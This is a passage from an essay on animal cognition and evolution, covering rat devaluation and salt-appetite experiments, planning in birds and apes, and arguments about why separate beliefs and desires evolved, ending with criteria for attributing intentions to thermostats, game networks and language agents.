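3. The rat can press the lever again, but no food comes.

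The third step, in which pressing the lever brings no food, matters because tasting the now-nasty food after each press could weaken even a habit. If no food comes, a habit should be as strong as it was before the rat fell ill. A rat that presses less than a suitable comparison rat must therefore be using two things it learned separately: that the lever goes with this food, and that this food is now bad.

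Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, let hungry rats earn one food by pressing a lever and gave them a second food free. One group then learned to dislike the earned food, and a control group learned to dislike the free food. When the rats got the lever back but it no longer produced food, those that disliked the earned food pressed less than the control group. This happened whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or in strict alternation within each session. Later tests showed that the two aversions were about equally strong. A general after-effect of the illness used to create the aversions would have slowed both groups, so the rats must have stored which food went with the lever.

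The rats might still not have stored the fact that pressing the lever produced food. The lever had regularly come before the food, as the bell did for Pavlov's dogs, so it may have attracted the rats as a sign of food and lost its attraction when the food became nasty. Later experimenters dealt with this by giving rats a single pole to push left for one food and right for another. The pole was equally a sign of both foods, but rats still pushed it less in the direction that had produced the food they no longer wanted.

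How close an act is to the food also matters. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two acts in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one session with sugar water as the reward, half the rats got the injection immediately and half got it six hours later, too late for them to connect the illness with the sugar. The next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second act less than the others but the first act just as often. In another experiment, all the rats fell ill after the sugar water, and some then tasted it again. Tasting it reduced the first act but did not affect the second.

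Balleine and colleagues take this as further support for Dickinson and Balleine's proposal of two processes, in which the Pavlovian process controls acts next to the food. If they are right, a drop in the last act before eating is weak evidence of practical inference. A drop in the earlier act is better evidence, because that act changes only when the rat has learned the food's new value.

### What long training changes

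Adams had got a different result in 1980. His rats learned to dislike the pellets but still pressed the lever as often as other rats when no pellets came. In most of their training sessions, food had become available only about once a minute, however fast they pressed. In 1982 he tested whether the amount of training made the difference. The table summarises three of his experiments, as described in Nelson's thesis on how rats form habits. The numbers of presses are approximate.

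| Training | Rewards earned | Presses | Did disliking the food reduce pressing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, every press rewarded | 100 | 100 | yes |
| Long, every press rewarded | 500 | 500 | no |
| Few presses rewarded, over 2 days | 100 | 500 | yes |
| Few presses rewarded, over 10 days | 100 | 500 | no |
| Few presses rewarded, short | 100 | 550 | yes |
| Few presses rewarded, long | 500 | 4,550 | no |
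| Few presses rewarded, short, with extra free food | 100 | 550 | no |

Once the lever produced the food again, the rats with long training pressed it less than the controls did, which shows that they too had learned to dislike the food. But until then their dislike had no effect on their pressing. They seem to have learned both that the lever produced the food and that the food was unpleasant, but not to have combined the two.

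The table doesn't fit very well with the obvious explanation that repeating an act turns it into a habit. Rats that pressed 500 times in two days still responded to the food's new value. The rats in the last row got their extra food while the lever was out of reach, so the food can't have strengthened pressing, but it had the same effect as long training. Perhaps an animal that has often enjoyed a food is slow to revalue it. Experiments with changes in hunger support this idea. After long training, rats ignored a change in their hunger unless they had first eaten enough of the food in their new state. This can't fully explain Adams's results, though, because his rats had clearly come to dislike the food.

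Long training doesn't always have this effect. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla reported in 1985 that rats remained sensitive to devaluation after extensive training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less for it after drinking alcohol than after drinking sugar water, although the alcohol might also have made them sluggish. Some rats became less sensitive over time, and others became more sensitive. Nelson found that well-trained rats responded to the food's value again when the size of the reward or the rule for earning it changed. A rat therefore seems to have both habits and something like practical inference, and it relies on habit mainly when its situation is stable.

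Practice has a similar effect in crickets. Mizunami and colleagues (2019) taught crickets to associate an odour with water. Crickets that weren't thirsty ignored the odour after minimal training but responded to it after extended training. The crickets' behaviour after minimal training is weaker evidence of inference than the rats' behaviour, because thirst might have switched the response on and off, as hunger does with a rat pup's sucking, without the crickets having stored what the odour led to.

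### Salt that the rats did not yet need

In a devaluation experiment, the rat already wants the food when it learns how to get it, so the fact is useful from the start. Some of the clearest evidence that rats can store a fact and use it later for a new desire comes from experiments with salt, because a laboratory rat can live for months without running short of salt.

Rats that are short of salt don't need to learn that salt relieves the shortage. *George Wolf and Innate Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite* (Spector, 2015) describes a 1965 experiment in which salt-deficient rats tasted salt solutions for the first time. They licked vigorously within seconds, even at a strength that rats normally avoid, but hardly touched solutions of potassium or calcium salts.

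In 1968 Krieckhaus and Wolf trained six groups of thirsty rats to press a lever. Three groups got solutions of different sodium salts, one got a potassium salt, one a calcium salt and one plain water. The experimenters then made all six groups short of sodium, let them drink as much water as they liked and gave them back the lever, which now produced nothing. The rats that had earned sodium pressed two to three times as much as the others. Two further groups, one trained with table salt and one with water, were not short of sodium at the test, and neither pressed much.

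Habit strength can't easily explain this. During training the rats were thirsty and valued what they earned as a drink. Rats trained with table salt pressed a lot when they were short of sodium but little otherwise, so they must have stored something about the drink's saltiness before the salt was of any use to them. They couldn't have discovered during the test that salt was now good, because there was none to taste.

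But the rats may have stored only a link between salt and the lever, or between salt and the whole box, and nothing about what pressing does. *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* shows that such links can guide behaviour. Rats drank salt solution in one compartment and water in the one next to it, on alternate days. With no drinks present, rats short of sodium preferred the salt compartment and normal rats preferred the water compartment. When the experimenters reversed the two groups' needs, the preferences reversed too. These rats only had to go to a place. In Krieckhaus and Wolf's experiment, the salt need could have made the lever attractive in the same way, and a rat that stays close to a lever and handles it will probably press it. Their experiment is therefore strong evidence that rats can apply a stored fact to a new need, but much weaker evidence that the rats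 represented pressing as a means of getting salt.

A more extreme case is that of rats that learned to avoid a small stick because disgustingly salty water followed it. When they first needed salt, they rushed to gnaw the stick. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational 'Wanting'*, use this result to argue against the view that desires for a learned cue simply come from past pleasure, since the rats had no pleasant experience with the stick.

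The result also shows that the rats had stored more than how good or bad the stick was. If they had stored only a value of −5 for it, a new need that tripled all their stored values would change −5 to −15, and they would avoid the stick even more. For the stick to become attractive, the rats had to link it with saltiness in particular, which the need for salt could then make good. According to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, the value of such a cue can change as soon as the body's state changes, before the animal has tasted the reward in that state. The paper also describes earlier experiments in which rats had tasted salt mixed with something sour or bitter. When they later needed salt, they sought out the sour or bitter liquid by itself.

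This looks like revaluing cues rather than practical inference. The salt water had always come whatever the rats did, so they had learned no way of getting it. Gnawing the stick didn't produce salt either, so a rat choosing a means to salt would have had little reason to gnaw it.

### Planning by birds and apes

Planning seems to require more than a new need, because the animal has to act now for something it will want later. Caroline Raby and colleagues reported in 2007 that western scrub-jays, which hide food, can do this. The birds spent mornings in one of two compartments, one where they always got breakfast and one where they never did. One evening they unexpectedly could hide pine nuts in both, and they hid about three times as many in the compartment without breakfast.

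Critics have answered that hoarding birds may have memories specialised for this one task. A jay might also hide more food in a place it associates with hunger, without thinking about the next morning. Studies with tools and tokens avoid the first objection. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, examines two of them, one by Mulcahy and Call (2006) with orangutans and bonobos and one by Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) with ravens.

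The apes learned to get a reward from an apparatus with a particular tool. Then, while the apparatus was blocked, they chose between that tool and three useless objects. They left the room for an hour or overnight and came back to find the apparatus open. The ravens learned to use a stone in a similar way and to exchange a bottle cap for food. They chose an object 15 minutes or 17 hours before they could use it. Random choices would have been correct 25% of the time, or 20% when a small piece of food was also on offer. Both species chose correctly much more often, and the ravens usually passed up the food.

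Lind simulated both experiments with a learner that cannot imagine the future. Like a model-free learner, it stores a value for each act in each situation, but it also stores a value for each situation. Whenever an act leads from one situation to another, the value of the act changes by the rule

new value = old value + 0.2 × (reward + value of the new situation − old value)

and the value of the situation it has just left changes in the same way. So a situation that regularly comes before a reward becomes rewarding itself, which psychologists call *conditioned reinforcement*.

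Suppose every value starts at 0 and the full reward is worth 6. (Lind's simulations start some values at 1 and subtract a small amount for each act.) On the first trial, the raven takes the bottle cap, meets the person who trades and gets the reward. Meeting the person is now worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, but taking the cap is still worth 0. On the second trial, taking the cap leads to something worth 1.2, so its value rises to 0.24. It rises to 0.62 on the third trial and reaches 5.98 after 35, the number of training trials the ravens had with the cap. If the small piece of food is worth 2, the learner will choose the cap about 50 times as often. Choosing by stored value alone can therefore produce behavior that looks like self-control and foresight.

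The simulated animals performed much like the real ones. The simulated ravens also did better than the simulated apes, as in the real experiments, because the ravens had more training and had already learned that the other objects were useless. A simpler learner without conditioned reinforcement could not reproduce the results. The simulation was least accurate for an experiment in which two new apes found a reward if they came back with the right tool, but did not have to use it. The real apes brought the tool on only 2 of 16 occasions, less often than the simulated ones. Mulcahy and Call had included this experiment to rule out simple learning from reward, but Lind thinks its result is hard to interpret.

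Lind concludes only that these studies do not rule out associative learning, which seems right. The ravens could still have been planning. An experimenter could test this by letting a raven discover, with no bottle caps around, that the person who trades food for caps now has only food the raven dislikes. If the raven then stopped choosing caps before it had traded one for the bad food, it would have to be using what it knew about the results of trading. Lind likewise recommends tests without rewards, as in outcome devaluation, because the ravens and apes kept earning rewards for correct choices throughout the experiments.

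### A monkey with a coconut

In a troop of about 1,000 rhesus monkeys on an island with plenty of coconuts, Comins and colleagues (2011) found one, known as 84J, that could open them. He carried each coconut to a concrete dock, the hardest and flattest surface on the island, and threw it down with a distinctive toss. He seems to have reasoned his way to this, but he may not have.

The monkey could perform a useful series of acts without reasoning about means. To reason about means, he has to bring about something he doesn't want for its own sake, such as having the coconut at the dock, because he represents it as making the difference to whether he gets the flesh. He should represent this connection as a fact about coconuts and concrete that would hold whoever threw the coconut, and he should change what he does if he learns that it no longer holds.

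The last condition is the easiest to test. If someone covered the dock with thick rubber and laid a concrete slab at the other end of the beach, a monkey that understood why the dock worked should take his coconuts to the slab, while one acting out of habit would keep throwing them at the rubber, at least for a while. Without such a test, we can't rule out that 84J once dropped a coconut on the dock by chance and repeated what worked. Comins and colleagues acknowledge that he could have learned by trial and error.

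The same doubt applies to more complex tool use. New Caledonian crows and great apes can use a short tool to get a longer one, and then use the longer one to reach food. But in many of these studies the two tools were close together, so the animal could have knocked the second loose by accident while waving the first. Experimenters have also often trained the steps separately. An animal can then link them into a chain in which each step has become rewarding because it leads to the next, as in Lind's model. Even a long chain need not involve any representation of the food as a goal. A rat that stops pressing a lever may therefore be better evidence of reasoning than a crow that uses two tools, since the length and complexity of a behavior are poor evidence of it.

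### Papineau's claim about new means

In 2001, Papineau claimed that animals use only means that they or their ancestors have used before. Pavlov's dogs were already evidence against this, so he considered a narrower claim. A dog may approach food in response to a new signal, but perhaps an animal never does something to get a result unless it or its ancestors have got that result by doing it before.

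Papineau thinks Dickinson's experiment with thirsty rats refutes this version too. Once the rats had drunk sugar water when thirsty, they worked for it, although neither they nor their ancestors had ever quenched their thirst by doing that work.

Dickinson concludes that the rats combined two sentence-like representations: that the act produces sugar water and that sugar water quenches thirst. Papineau agrees that they made an inference but thinks they needed only ordinary associations. On his account, the rats came to want sugar water for itself because it had satisfied their hunger, and they became disposed to perform the act whenever they wanted it. Drinking it when thirsty then linked thirst to this want, so thirst made them want sugar water, and wanting it led them to perform the act.

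This explanation would also cover outcome devaluation, because a rat that no longer wants the pellets lacks the desire that triggers its disposition to press. If it is right, these experiments are good evidence that rats have desires for particular outcomes, but weaker evidence that they have separate beliefs. The rat's desire for pellets would be separate from any one act, but its information about the lever would exist only as a disposition to press when it wants pellets. It couldn't use that information to predict, for instance, that pellets will appear when another rat presses.

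The salt experiments show that Papineau's original claim is also rather unclear. Krieckhaus and Wolf's rats had got salt by pressing, but they had never relieved a shortage of salt that way. Their pressing counts as a new means if we describe the end as relieving the shortage, but not if we describe it as getting salt.

Papineau then fell back on the suggestion that only humans can learn about means by watching. He tells a third-hand story about monkeys at a research station in Puerto Rico. Their trainers sometimes put coconuts in the campfire to burst them open, but the monkeys never seemed to learn the trick by watching. Even when one monkey did learn it, the others didn't copy it.

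Japanese quail do better. Akins and Zentall (1998) let quail watch other quail either peck or step on a treadle. The watchers copied what they saw only if the other bird got food for it. Dorrance and Zentall (2001) found that the watchers also had to be hungry *while they watched*. A bird that had stored the fact that pecking brings food should have been able to use it later, when it became hungry. Papineau suggests that seeing another bird eat may reward a hungry quail and so strengthen its tendency to copy. Or perhaps quail that aren't hungry pay no attention to food. The quail are a counterexample to his suggestion about humans, but on either explanation they don't store a fact they have no present use for.

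Bumblebees can also learn a method by watching other bees, and they sometimes improve on it. Loukola and colleagues (2017) trained bees to roll a ball to the centre of a platform for sugar water. The trained bees moved the farthest of three balls, because the other two were glued down. When bees that had watched them were tested with all the balls free, they usually moved the nearest ball, even if it was a different colour from the one they had seen move. So they were not just copying the trained bees' movements. They might have learned the fact that a ball at the centre goes with sugar water, and found their own way to get one there. Alternatively, watching may have made balls in general attractive, and the nearest may have been the easiest to move.

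An animal that understood causes could learn how to achieve a goal without watching another animal do it. Blaisdell and colleagues (2006) tested whether rats understand causes. The rats learned that a light came before a tone and also before food. When they later heard the tone, they looked for food, as if they inferred that the light had come on. But when they produced the tone themselves by pressing a new lever, they looked for food less. This makes sense if they understood that the light had not caused the tone this time, so they had no reason to expect food.

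Critics replied that a rat busy with a lever has less opportunity to visit the feeder. In *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, Bowers and Timberlake (2018) replicated the main result but also recorded a wider range of behaviour in finer detail. Some of this behaviour contradicted both explanations. Rats clearly treat a tone differently when they have produced it themselves, but it is uncertain whether they do so because they represent what causes what.

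## Why natural selection might favour separate beliefs and desires

Habit often serves an animal well enough. Adams's well-trained rats kept pressing the lever for food they had come to dislike, but in ordinary life a rat's food seldom becomes unpleasant so suddenly. A brain that stores facts and goals separately, and combines them to act, takes energy to build and time to use. Some theorists think that in return it let animals do new things, and others think it let them do the old things with fewer resources.

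### Flexible responses to a varied world

Godfrey-Smith argued in 1996 that the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with a complex environment. As Spurrett explains, "complex" here means varied in ways that matter to the animal in question. Sterelny's account of decoupled representation develops the same idea. Applied to beliefs and desires, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. In a complex environment, the best act changes with the circumstances, and no single cue reliably indicates which act is best.
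2. An animal with a fixed response to each cue will therefore often do the wrong thing.
3. An animal with separate beliefs and desires can fit its acts to the circumstances.
4. So selection favours separate beliefs and desires in complex environments, provided they bring in more than they cost.

Moths illustrate the second step. Flying towards light served them well enough until people made candles.

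However, a complex environment doesn't always favour flexible individuals. A whole population can also respond to complexity, as Godfrey-Smith (2012) discusses in *Complex individuals, complex populations*. For instance, if some of a plant's seeds sprout at the first rain and others wait a year, some will survive whether or not a drought follows, even though no seed has detected whether one is coming.

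A single response may also be good enough everywhere. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, compare a jellyfish that always swims fast with one that flees only when it senses a strong enough touch. With one set of payoffs from their paper, the second jellyfish's advantage over the first is

5*c* − 10*m* − *s*,

where *c* is the chance that it stays calm when there is no predator, *m* is the chance that it misses a predator that is there, and *s* is the cost of its sensor. Suppose the sensor costs 1.2. If the jellyfish makes both kinds of error equally often, the sensor is good enough to keep each at 27.4%, and the advantage is 5 × 0.726 − 10 × 0.274 − 1.2 = −0.31. It would do better with no sensor at all. If it flees at weaker touches, it flees needlessly half the time but misses only 11.5% of predators, and the advantage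 becomes 5 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.115 − 1.2 = 0.15. The jumpier jellyfish is wrong more often overall, because predators are present only a quarter of the time, but it avoids the more expensive mistake.

This model supports the first two steps of the argument, though poor sensors are worth having only if the animal can control its most harmful errors. But the jellyfish needs only a reflex, so the model explains why animals respond to their surroundings but not why any of them came to represent facts and goals separately.

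Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, come closer to the third step. They simulated prey that had to cross a grid to safety while a predator hunted them. Some prey planned before each move by imagining what they and the predator might do next. Others chose a whole route that had worked before and followed it to the end. The two kinds survived about equally often in open spaces and in very cluttered ones. The planners survived clearly more often only at intermediate levels of clutter, where the prey could hide and had several good routes.

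Planning was also more useful the farther the prey could see. Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning became worthwhile when vertebrates moved onto land about 380 million years ago, which let them see about a hundred times as far and gave them much more time to act. However, the habit-driven prey in their simulation could not change course when the predator moved. Prey with a separate reflex for each position of the predator could have, but the simulation did not include any.

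Schulz disputes the third step on this point. *The adaptive importance of cognitive efficiency* (2010) argues that animals driven by reflexes can be as flexible as animals with beliefs and desires. For any list of circumstances, an animal could in principle have a reflex for each one. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* similarly points out that simpler mechanisms can often explain flexible behaviour.

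This is true of any list of cases drawn up in advance, but something has to put the right reflexes in place. Natural selection can do this only for combinations that the animal's ancestors met, and learning from reward only for combinations that the animal has met itself. Schulz accepts that some decisions are hard to make by reflex. For example, an animal that knows A causes both B and C could try to get B by acting on A, without wasting effort on C. But he argues that a reflexive animal could do nearly as well if it learned quickly enough.

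That reply fails if the first mistake is fatal or the opportunity comes only once, because fast learning then can't replace inference. So the flexibility argument seems to hold in a narrower form, in which separate beliefs and desires help with combinations of circumstance and need that are new to both the animal and its lineage.

### Fewer things to store

In *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, Schulz thinks representations evolved mainly because they let organisms do "the same things better". His example is an ape deciding whether to join a coalition, where there are four kinds of coalition worth joining and four ways of inviting an ape to join, such as a hand gesture or an eye movement. An ape with only reflexes needs 16 of them, one for each combination. An ape with representations could have four links to a state that represents a good coalition, four to a state that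 represents an invitation, and one rule to accept when both states are active, for a total of nine. Drayson (2018), in *Armin W. Schulz, Efficient Cognition*, a review of Schulz's book, reports a similar example in which 16 dispositions are reduced to eight.

Separating facts from needs can save much more. Suppose an animal moves among ten landmarks and has ten needs, such as water, shade and salt, each of which it can meet in one place. With a direct rule for every case ("at the fallen tree and thirsty, go north"), it needs up to 10 × 10 = 100 rules. It could instead store the position of each landmark and, for each need, the position of whatever meets it. That makes 20 items, plus a procedure for finding the direction from one position to another.

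| | Direct rules | Separate items |
|---|---|---|
| Stored at the start | 100 | 20, plus the procedure |
| Changes needed when the water moves | 10 | 1 |
| Additions for a new need | 10 | 1 |
| Additions for a new landmark | 10 | 1 |
| Outings that give practice with each one, out of 200 | 2 | 20 |

The last row holds if the outings are spread evenly over the 100 cases. It also shows that the flexibility and efficiency arguments are more closely related than Schulz suggests. A full set of direct rules may be just as flexible, but an animal that has to learn them needs about ten times as much experience to get the same practice with each.

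Drayson doubts that such counts measure a real burden. An animal driven by reflexes just has the connections, without looking through a list of 100 rules or paying attention to them. It is unclear how to compare the energy these connections use with the time and effort that inference takes. Schulz also argues that fewer connections would save brain tissue. Drayson replies that this is an improvement only if the brain still works well enough and the energy saved is useful. A bigger body, for example, is an advantage only where there is enough food to sustain it.

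These objections make the first row of the table hard to interpret, but they affect the other rows less. When the water moves, an animal with direct rules must correct ten of them, and it will go to the wrong place from any landmark whose rule it hasn't yet corrected. The efficiency argument is therefore strongest for learning and adjustment.

None of this explains why the division should fall between facts and goals. Simon Fraser University's *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* draws on economics to suggest that it falls there because the two depend on information from different sources. A long evolutionary history has established that food is good for an animal, but only the individual can know where the food is today. Selection can therefore build in the goal and leave the individual to find out the facts. This would also explain why animals want food for itself rather than wanting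 only offspring. Papineau, in *The Evolution of Knowledge*, adds that our ancestors often could not have worked out which acts would lead to more offspring, so selection gave them more immediate goals, like food and warmth, that they could pursue effectively.

The economic argument supports goals better than it supports beliefs. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, considers an individual that chooses repeatedly among options with unknown odds, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. If the individual values what it gets correctly, it can do as well as evolution could make it do by following a simple rule that involves no beliefs about probabilities. This fits Spurrett's view that animals could have ranked their acts by value before they had anything like beliefs. He compares this to the tin can, which was worth having even though it was patented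 more than forty years before a general-purpose opener.

### When separate states don't pay

With *n* situations and *m* needs, direct rules require up to *n* × *m* stored items. Separate storage requires *n* + *m* items, plus the resources used by the procedure that works on them. Suppose that procedure uses as many resources as 30 stored items. With ten situations and ten needs, separate storage takes the equivalent of 50 items, compared with up to 100 for direct rules. With five of each, it takes the equivalent of 40, compared with up to 25. An animal with only one need never saves storage this way, however many situations it faces, though it could still benefit from having less to relearn when things change.

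The saving also depends on how regularly facts and needs interact. In open country, one procedure gives the right direction from any landmark to anything the animal needs. If a thicket blocks the way from the rock to the pool, the animal has to store an exception. Fifteen exceptions would raise the total from 20 items to 35, still far fewer than 100. But if every pair of landmark and need required its own exception, the animal would have to store all 100 cases, and storing the separate items as well would save nothing. Schulz therefore expects representations to be useful where an animal can work out what to do from a few variables. For instance, an ape might choose well among coalitions by considering little more than their size and its own rank.

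Inference takes time, which some animals don't have. Cockroaches run when hairs at the tip of the abdomen detect a nearby gust of air, which often comes from a predator. Suppose this reflex saves a cockroach in 90% of attacks, while working out the best escape route would save it in 99% of attacks if it had time to finish and in none if it didn't. Deliberation would then be better only if the cockroach had time for it in more than about 91% of attacks (0.90 ÷ 0.99).

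Each step of an inference can also go wrong. If the animal gets the landmark's position, the water's position and the comparison each right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all three right only 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the time. A well-practised direct rule that is right 95% of the time would be more reliable. Early in life, or just after a change, inference may do better, because the animal has had little practice with each direct rule.

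### Why undivided signals persist

Because of these drawbacks, selection can favour keeping simple signals even in animals that can reason. When the response is urgent, the situation is common and the right act hardly ever changes, a signal like the hen's food call prompts that act faster and probably more reliably than inference would. Inference is worth the delay when situations are rare or changeable.

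Papineau thinks means-end reasoning works alongside an older system that it leaves mostly unchanged. On his view, nearly all human activity still depends on fast, specialised processes, and we reason when the stakes are high and there is time. He compares this to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has measured them. The fast process still produces the same result after the slow one has corrected it. If she has to point quickly to the longer line, she'll probably point to the one that looks longer, but she would bet money on her measurement.

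Two systems in one body can prompt incompatible acts, but this problem existed before reasoning evolved. Spurrett asks us to imagine an animal with a separate body part for every activity, such as drinking or scratching its head. It would be huge, and most of its parts would rarely be in use. Real animals use the same limbs for many purposes, so a dog can't walk and scratch at the same time. The physiologist Charles Sherrington used the term *final common path* for the last point in the nervous system at which such a conflict can be settled.

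Undivided signals compete for these paths too. One may direct the legs towards food while another directs the animal to sit and scratch. A fixed order of priority could resolve such conflicts, but choosing by value would be more efficient. An animal with only undivided signals may therefore already benefit from something like preferences, and later kinds of control could use the same arrangement.

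### Papineau on a system for combining information

Some evolutionary psychologists compare the mind to a Swiss Army knife, with a separate tool, or *module*, for each task, such as recognising faces or detecting cheats. Papineau thinks such a mind would need an extra module to make a decision using information from several others.

Papineau starts from a creature he calls "unthinking". It has modules that register what is going on, modules that produce behaviour, and links between them that genes or learning set up. The creature may behave in very complicated ways, but its general knowledge exists only in the links. For Papineau, *means-end reasoning* requires a mechanism that combines separate pieces of general information, such as "A causes B" and "B causes C", and uses them to choose what to do. People clearly have such a mechanism, since nobody could have found out by habit that a rocket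 of a certain design would reach the moon.

Papineau thinks at least part of this mechanism must be an adaptation, whereas the ability to do arithmetic is probably a *by-product*, a trait that came along with others that selection favoured. He argues that reasoning makes no difference unless its conclusions can change behaviour. Someone who decides to post a letter when she next sees a postbox, for example, has created a new link between seeing a postbox and acting. In an unthinking creature, only genes and conditioning can create such links. Papineau finds it hard to believe that a cultural invention could have added another way of creating them without some change in the brain's inherited design.

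The change need not have been large. Rats can use what they know about a maze to work out a new route, which Papineau counts as means-end reasoning about one subject, space. Evolution could have extended an ability like this to other subjects. He sees a hint of this in how often people think about abstract problems in terms of shapes and positions.

One of his own speculations may weaken the argument that a new power was necessary. He suggests in *Human Minds* that imagining somebody succeed could give a person a faint version of the reward, and so strengthen her tendency to do the same thing. If so, imagination could change behaviour through ordinary learning from reward. The brain would still have to produce the right images, but it might not need a new way to create links.

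Papineau treats *theoretical reasoning*, the ability to form accurate beliefs about a wide range of subjects, as a by-product of means-end reasoning and of understanding other minds. Someone who understands that beliefs can be false can want to avoid having a false one, for instance about whether there is a tiger in the tree. She can then use means-end reasoning to find a reliable way to settle the question, so on this account theoretical reasoning needs no further evolution.

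One of his examples is a medical test for a cancer that 1% of people have. The test detects every case, but it also comes back positive for 10% of people who don't have the cancer. Most people badly misjudge how likely someone who tests positive is to have the cancer. Out of 1,000 people, 10 with the cancer and 99 without it will test positive, so the chance is 10 ÷ 109, or about 9%. A person who wants the right answer, and knows that her guesses about such things are unreliable, can do this calculation even though nothing in her evolutionary past prepared her for it.

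Papineau adds that selection may later have made people want truth for its own sake. True beliefs help people get what they want, but our ancestors may not have noticed this, and those who liked finding things out would have benefited anyway. This could explain why people investigate the origin of the universe or remember that garden snails are hermaphrodites. But Papineau acknowledges that such curiosity might come more from culture than from genes.

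### Whether language had to come first

Language is the most familiar explanation of what sets human thought apart, but Papineau thinks it is incomplete until we know what people used language for. Language might have mattered because it let them share facts, coordinate their actions, keep records or draw inferences.

One argument holds that reasoning came before language. If language evolved to give people more information, they must already have been able to reason with that information, or it would not have helped them. Papineau replies that early language might have conveyed only particular facts, such as "a tiger is coming", which even an unthinking creature could use. General statements and the ability to reason with them could then have developed together. He has no definite objection to this account, but he is equally open to the idea that some means-end reasoning existed before language,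 because the step from an unthinking creature to one that can discuss general facts is so large.

He is more doubtful that understanding other minds came first. Theories differ on whether people predict what others will do by applying general principles about minds or by imagining themselves making the same decision, but both methods seem to presuppose means-end reasoning.

Millikan thinks an animal needs negation to develop concepts that aren't directly tied to action, which might suggest a larger role for language. But in *Reply to Alison Springle*, she writes that she is no longer sure of any argument that language has to come before "declarative thought" or arise together with it. By this term she means thought that represents facts without being tied to a particular use. She still thinks language helps such thought enormously. Language can help because a sentence can state a fact that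 the hearer has never observed and has no use for yet, and adding "not" is enough to deny it.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Schulz observes that, on his account, natural selection would favour separate beliefs and desires in much the same environments as on Sterelny's and Millikan's, namely complicated social, spatial and causal ones. Finding that the best reasoners live in complicated groups would therefore not help us choose between the flexibility and efficiency explanations.

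A better test would be a species that has many needs and meets many situations, but for which the right response to each combination has stayed the same for thousands of generations. Selection would have had time to build all the reflexes, so the species would not need to separate facts from goals for the sake of flexibility. Separating them would still reduce how much it has to store. If such species passed tests like outcome devaluation more often than their relatives with fewer needs, that would support the efficiency explanation.

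Comparisons like this require separate beliefs and desires to have evolved more than once. Godfrey-Smith thinks learning from reward probably evolved several times, because the lineages that have it are scattered across the evolutionary tree. If separate beliefs and desires also evolved several times, biologists could look for what those lineages had in common beforehand.

Simulations can vary one factor at a time. *Neuroevolution Results in Emergence of Short-Term Memory for Goal-Directed Behavior* (2012) reports that agents that evolved in unpredictable environments reached more goals than agents that evolved in predictable ones, which gives some support to the idea that selection favours flexibility in unpredictable environments. A further experiment could give the agents several needs and reduce their fitness for every connection in their networks. If agents in predictable worlds evolved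 separate representations of facts and needs, but only when connections reduced fitness, efficiency would be the better explanation. Flexibility would be the better explanation if separate representations evolved only when the agents kept meeting new combinations of facts and needs.

Simulations can't establish what happened in real animals. Drayson points out that an adaptation must be heritable and affect survival and reproduction. Schulz, Drayson notes, doesn't discuss whether this kind of decision-making is heritable. Researchers could test whether animals of one species differ in how readily they respond to a change in a food's value, whether their offspring resemble them in this, and whether the more responsive ones leave more descendants when food supplies change.

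Whether this kind of reasoning requires language may be easier to settle, at least if the answer is no. A single clear case of an animal without language combining general facts from unrelated subjects to choose a new act would show that it doesn't.

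## What would justify attributing intentions to an artificial system

Engineers can build machines that have some of the abilities in the evolutionary account and lack others. On Millikan's account, a human intention comes from an inference that combines facts with a goal, and it then stays in place so that its owner can plan around it. That suggests four questions to ask about a machine:

1. Does it hold facts that it could use for purposes nobody has set yet?
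2. Can it hold a goal when it knows no way of reaching it?
3. Does it combine the facts with the goal when it acts?
4. Does the resulting decision stay fixed long enough for the machine to plan around it?

### Three machines

A thermostat does badly on all four criteria. Its closed switch does nothing except start the boiler. If the boiler breaks, the setting stays at 20 degrees, so one could say the thermostat still has a goal but has lost the means of achieving it. However, no new fact could lead it to another means.

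Suppose engineers train a network to play a board game by letting it play millions of games and strengthening whatever led to wins. The trained network picks a move from the current position without looking ahead. Some of its internal states may track which pieces are under threat. But if its owner decides that it should now lose to a child, the network has no separate goal to change. It will keep choosing moves that tend to win until someone retrains it, much as Adams's rats kept pressing a lever for food they had come to dislike.

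A game-playing program that searches ahead keeps the rules separate from its scoring of final positions, so it can play to lose as soon as someone reverses the scoring. It combines facts with a goal, but only within one game, so this ability is one of Hurley's "islands of practical rationality".

The third machine is a *language agent*. It is built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. Other software stores notes and goals as ordinary sentences and feeds them to the model. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes agents of this kind that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a description of its job, relationships and goals. The software records what the agent observes, picks out the records that seem relevant, and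 has the model write a plan for the next day. The software stores the plan with these records, and the plan shapes what the agent does, though events can change it. One agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like and used their answers.

This design seems to satisfy all four conditions. A note that the café closes at eight could bear on a party, a job or a dinner date. The goals could include impossible ones, such as squaring the circle. The model receives the notes and goals together, and a stored plan can limit later plans.

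However, storing a sentence in a file labelled "goals" does not make it a desire. The model learned from a huge amount of text about parties and might have produced much the same plan whatever the notes contained. One could test this by changing a single note to say that the café is closed on the day of the party, then seeing whether the agent moves the party and corrects the invitations.

| | Thermostat | Game network without search | Language agent with stored notes |
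|---|---|---|---|
| Facts for purposes not yet set | no | probably not; what it registers serves only its choice of move | yes, if the notes really guide it |
| Goal with no known route | only in that the setting stays put | no | yes, as a stored sentence |
| Combines facts and goal | no | no | apparently, if the model uses both |
| Decision it can plan around | no | no; it chooses afresh at every move | yes, if it keeps to its stored plans |

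### Whether training can give a state a function

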